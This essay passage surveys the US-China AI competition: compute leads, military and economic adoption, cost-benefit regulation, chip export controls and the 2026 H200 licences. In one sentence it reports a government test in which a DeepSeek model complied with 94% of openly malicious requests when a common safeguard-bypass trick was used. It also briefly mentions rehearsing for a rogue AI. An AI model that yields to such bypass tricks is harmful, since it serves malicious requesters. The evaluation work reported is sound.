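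Success at the frontier means staying ahead and never being surprised by a Chinese breakthrough. Kahl said in a Carnegie interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), that about 75% of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by American companies, and that China had about 15%. Kahl and Mitre want to protect this advantage with strict export controls and better security at the laboratories. But because Chinese models are only months behind, they expect victory to depend on who uses the technology best.

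For the armed forces and intelligence agencies, success means turning new models into working tools before China does. Kahl expects the biggest gains in analysing the huge amounts of data from satellites and other sensors. Kahl and Mitre complain that American agencies buy slowly and get the newest models late, while Beijing can oblige its companies to help the military. They want agencies and AI companies to develop tools together, such as defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

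The economic contest is about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and offices without causing enough unemployment to destabilize politics. In 2024 China installed about 300,000 industrial robots and the United States about 35,000. Kahl thinks China's ageing population makes its government more comfortable with replacing workers. He and Mitre propose tax credits for AI in manufacturing and much more money for retraining.

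Abroad, success means that most of the world runs on American chips, models and data centres. American companies invest where customers have money, such as the Gulf states, and neglect much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China offers poorer countries a package that can include power supply and roads as well as a data centre. Kahl wants Washington to subsidise investment in the regions that companies neglect. He cares about whose models people use partly because of an exercise he runs at Stanford. Students enter their memos on a South China Sea crisis into one American and one Chinese model, and the two models predict very different Chinese responses.

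The last contest is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries benefit from avoiding. Kahl and Mitre recommend rehearsing responses to a rogue AI or catastrophic misuse, and sharing information with China about incidents and methods of controlling AI.

### Better models or wider use

Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Broderick McDonald, a researcher at Oxford and King's College London, care less about the frontier than Kahl and Mitre do. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), an essay in the Stimson Center's Red Cell series, they argue that using AI throughout the economy matters more than having a slightly better model. They cite the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who has argued that countries usually gain more from spreading a technology widely than from making small improvements to it.

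Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in this. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. In 2024 it generated more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India combined. It also has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, and Klaassen and McDonald believe engineers innovate faster when they work close to the factory. Only about 40% of American and European firms have built AI into their work.

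Some of this evidence reflects the size of China's industry more than its use of AI. Dividing Kahl's robot figures by the number of manufacturing workers gives about 2.9 new robots per thousand workers in China and 2.7 in the United States. A robot may also repeat one weld all day without advanced AI. The size of China's industry would still matter in a long war, because the side that could build more drones and missiles would have an advantage even if its factories were not unusually modern.

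Wider use of AI can raise a country's output more than a better model can, unless the better model is far ahead. For illustration, suppose American AI raises the output of workers who use it by 20%, Chinese AI raises it by 17%, and 40% of American workers and 60% of Chinese workers use it. Output then rises by 8% in the United States and by 10.2% in China. The United States could catch up by getting 51% of its workers to use AI, which is probably easier than inventing a much better model. But if American AI raised users' output by 40% and 40% of American workers still used it, China would need 94% of its workers to use its own AI to match the American gain.

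The adoption argument therefore depends on a small gap between the best American and Chinese models. On the 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly a country builds useful applications. Chris McGuire replied that no advantage in applications could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. Both could be right, since they were discussing leads of different lengths, but the lead is now much nearer to Mallaby's figure. Anthropic also sees adoption as one of the main fronts of the competition but ranks model intelligence above it.

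Klaassen and McDonald would speed up adoption by winning public trust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They want outside evaluation of AI systems, openness about how organisations use them, and serious help for workers who lose out. But it isn't clear that these measures would create trust. Europe regulates technology more strictly than the United States, and they give no evidence that Europeans trust or use AI more. They themselves attribute China's high trust mainly to improvements that technology has made to daily life there, which regulation alone cannot reproduce.

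### Regulating AI like cars and drugs

Arbel and Tokson want American leadership to mean AI that is more useful, reliable and safe, as well as more capable. They would regulate AI with the same cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to other industries. A regulator would adopt a rule if the harm it was expected to prevent exceeded its expected costs, including any loss of competitiveness. Companies would still compete, but the risk of being sued, at least, would give them a reason to test their systems properly.

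Suppose a testing rule costs American companies $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 1% to 0.7%. The expected benefit is $3 billion a year, so the rule is worth having. If officials think the delay also helps China, and value that loss at $4 billion a year, the total cost is $5 billion and the rule is no longer worth having. An official who puts no limit on the value of the lead would reject every rule that slowed anything down, however much harm it prevented. Arbel and Tokson object to this habit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice".

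Opponents of heavy regulation also support cost-benefit analysis. In comments to the government, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, asked agencies to count each AI rule's effect on innovation and American competitiveness. It also wants rules to expire unless lawmakers renew them, and regulators to hold back while they learn more. Nobody knows the chance of a trillion-dollar accident to within a third of a percentage point, so the two sides could use the same method and reach opposite answers. Waiting for better information makes sense when people can repair any damage done in the meantime, but not when the first accident could be irreversible.

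Arbel and Tokson's hope that safe products will win customers has some support. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, while American models obeyed 8%. A bank or hospital would presumably care about that difference. Yet The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, so many users are happy with AI that is cheap and good enough.

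### What rules cost American companies

The third premise of the case for racing is that regulation and delay hurt the United States more than China. *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives one of the strongest arguments that rules slow American firms. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so a start-up with much less revenue may pay nearly as much as a giant to understand a new law. A company that operates nationally also has to satisfy the strictest requirement of every state at once, and can end up obeying a combination of rules that no legislature chose. The Cato Institute would also count what companies could have made with the money and staff that compliance takes up.

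To indicate the size of the effect, the centre cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law will cost the American economy $98–112 billion. That is roughly a sixth of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But the projection is about privacy, and it measures the cost of having many different laws. A single federal safety law would avoid most of that cost. The projection also doesn't show how far American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, which the premise depends on.

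A lead over China is a lead in time, so rules threaten it only if they cause delay. Publishing a safety plan or paying an auditor costs money, which the frontier laboratories have. These costs are harder on start-ups, but few start-ups train frontier models. Most build products on other companies' models, so the centre's argument is really about adoption. This is a problem for Klaassen and McDonald, who want both strict oversight and fast adoption.

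The waiting period that Dario Amodei proposes, however, would use up about a third of a six-month lead, according to Eli Lifland's estimate. The premise is therefore a weak objection to disclosure rules and audits, but a much stronger one to rules that deliberately slow research.

The argument also assumes that Chinese companies are less regulated than American ones. But China checks new models too, so in ordinary times American companies that file safety reports are not alone in facing requirements, though Beijing could waive its checks in an emergency.

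### The dispute over chips

Graylin describes Washington's strategy as maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips and technology to Beijing. Most critics of the race reject the acceleration but disagree with one another about the denial.

The Biden administration imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. McGuire told Mallaby that officials expected AI to improve rapidly as developers used more compute. They also saw that Washington could control the supply of advanced chips. Five companies, from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, and every advanced chip factory needs American technology. The United States therefore claims authority over advanced chips even when a foreign company makes them.

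Mallaby supported the controls in the Washington Post at the time but has since changed his mind. He began to doubt them when DeepSeek produced an impressive model after more than two years of restrictions. Smugglers were bringing chips into China, and Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. McGuire admitted that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. In April 2026 Mallaby wrote in The New York Times that the controls had failed and that the two countries should negotiate an agreement on AI safety, according to The Wire China. Under the bargain he proposed, as summarised in Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026), Washington would scrap the controls and the two countries would work together to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

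McGuire answered that the controls were always meant to take effect gradually. A good model in early 2025 might have cost $500 million, which a determined Chinese effort could afford. But each new generation needs more compute, so a shortage hurts more. Chinese companies themselves say they lack compute, and McGuire thinks the loopholes should be closed. Estimates of the American lead have mostly grown since the spring, which supports his argument a little, though the laboratories' defences against distillation may partly explain the growth.

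Paul Triolo, who has written with Graylin on why nobody can win an AI arms race, thinks the controls are harmful as well as ineffective. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, he estimates that they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. He argues that they provoked China into restricting exports of rare earths, metals that makers of electric cars and many other products need. Like Robert Wright, he fears that the controls make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. He also thinks no worldwide safety rules can work while Washington is trying to hold China back.

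There is good evidence of China's retaliation. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that it has turned export controls into a contest in which both countries have leverage. Bresnick (2026), who opposes relaxing the controls, writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's rare earth restrictions frightened Washington into a technological truce that may sacrifice America's long-term advantage.

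Triolo's claim that the controls block cooperation on safety is less convincing now, because the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 with the controls still in force. He also says China's leading AI developers have little or no connection with its military. Anthropic disagrees and says the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

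### A lead that pays for caution

The defence of the controls most interesting to critics of racing builds on an idea familiar from Leopold Aschenbrenner, that a lead leaves room for caution. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies that idea to chips. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and prevented distillation. It also expects Beijing to be more willing to discuss safety with a country that is well ahead.

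Anthropic bases its forecast of 12 to 24 months on China's shortage of chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that clever methods cannot replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover them. The paper does not show how Anthropic calculated the 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

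A larger lead also allows American laboratories to be cautious but does not ensure that they will be. Anthropic's paper recommends closing the loopholes in the controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI. None of these measures would set safety rules for American laboratories, which could use up the lead racing each other. Amodei addressed this gap four months later with a proposal for pacing, but it is unclear whether Congress will adopt it.

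The best policy also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues for selling China more chips if it is still far off, because American companies would lose customers under export controls while China builds its own chip industry. If superintelligence is only a few years away, China may not have time to catch up in chips, and the lost sales matter much less. It is therefore at least consistent to favor loose controls if you expect superintelligence late, or tight controls if you expect it soon. It is harder to defend the view that Nvidia should sell China the chips to build superintelligence if you also believe that it is near and that America must get there first.

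### A year of H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. "This decision is nuts," Jake Sullivan told The New York Times. In January the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) put the change into effect. Officials had refused export licences for such chips by default, but would now judge each application separately.

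The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limited sales of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could have bought 500,000. Those chips would have about six times the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that Washington should consider total compute and allow sales only while America's overall advantage stays large. This seems a better test, because many older chips can do the work of fewer new ones.

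Beijing then kept the chips out. Chinese customs officers were told in January to block H200 imports, AI Central reports, and Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese makers. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

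Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so one quarter's sales would roughly match the computing power of the whole Horinger campus. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

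The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on data centres abroad. Data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes must identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

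The year's events support both sides of the dispute. China's reluctance to buy suggests Triolo is right that the controls have strengthened its wish for independence. It also weakens the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. But Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of chips as soon as they could, a sign that homemade ones were not good enough. The November rule covers part of the gap that Mallaby complained about, so he may have been too early in judging the controls a failure.

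Enforcement is still a weakness. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the president's wish for good relations with Xi limits how firmly the controls are enforced.

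### One race or five?

Kahl does not expect his approach to end the race. He told Chivvis that the race was "baked in" by rivalry between the two states and between the companies, and that the chance of a slowdown under Trump was zero. He thought only that Washington did not need to speed it up. Chivvis objected that caution should come first, because falling behind China would be bad but not catastrophic, whereas unregulated AI could be. Kahl replied that the competition also carries a risk of catastrophe in the form of a war over Taiwan, which he thinks American drones and AI could help deter.

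Broadening the competition weakens the case for haste in business and industry, because a country that automates its ports slowly or loses customers in Brazil can try again later.

The military contest is more worrying. Kahl and Mitre want the armed forces to get new models earlier and buy them faster. Pete Hegseth's order to deploy models within 30 days of release does that, but it also treats tests as obstacles. Kahl would not approve of its approach to testing, since his Pentagon office drafted the rule that people must exercise judgement over autonomous weapons. But a government that hears it is losing four more races may rush all of them.

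The goals can also conflict. Kahl names Brazil and Indonesia among the populous countries where he expects huge American investment in AI, and both now need special licences for American chips. A stricter rule protects the American lead over China but makes it easier for Huawei to sell to those countries. With five goals, officials have to make that trade-off openly, which is better than pursuing speed alone, but the goals don't determine how strict the rule should be.

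Anyone who accepts the dominance doctrine, which holds that the contest over frontier AI decides every other contest, will find that this alternative does not address the hardest problem. Kahl and Mitre would have the government monitor the laboratories closely and rehearse for disasters, but nothing in their programme would stop an American company from automating its own research next year.
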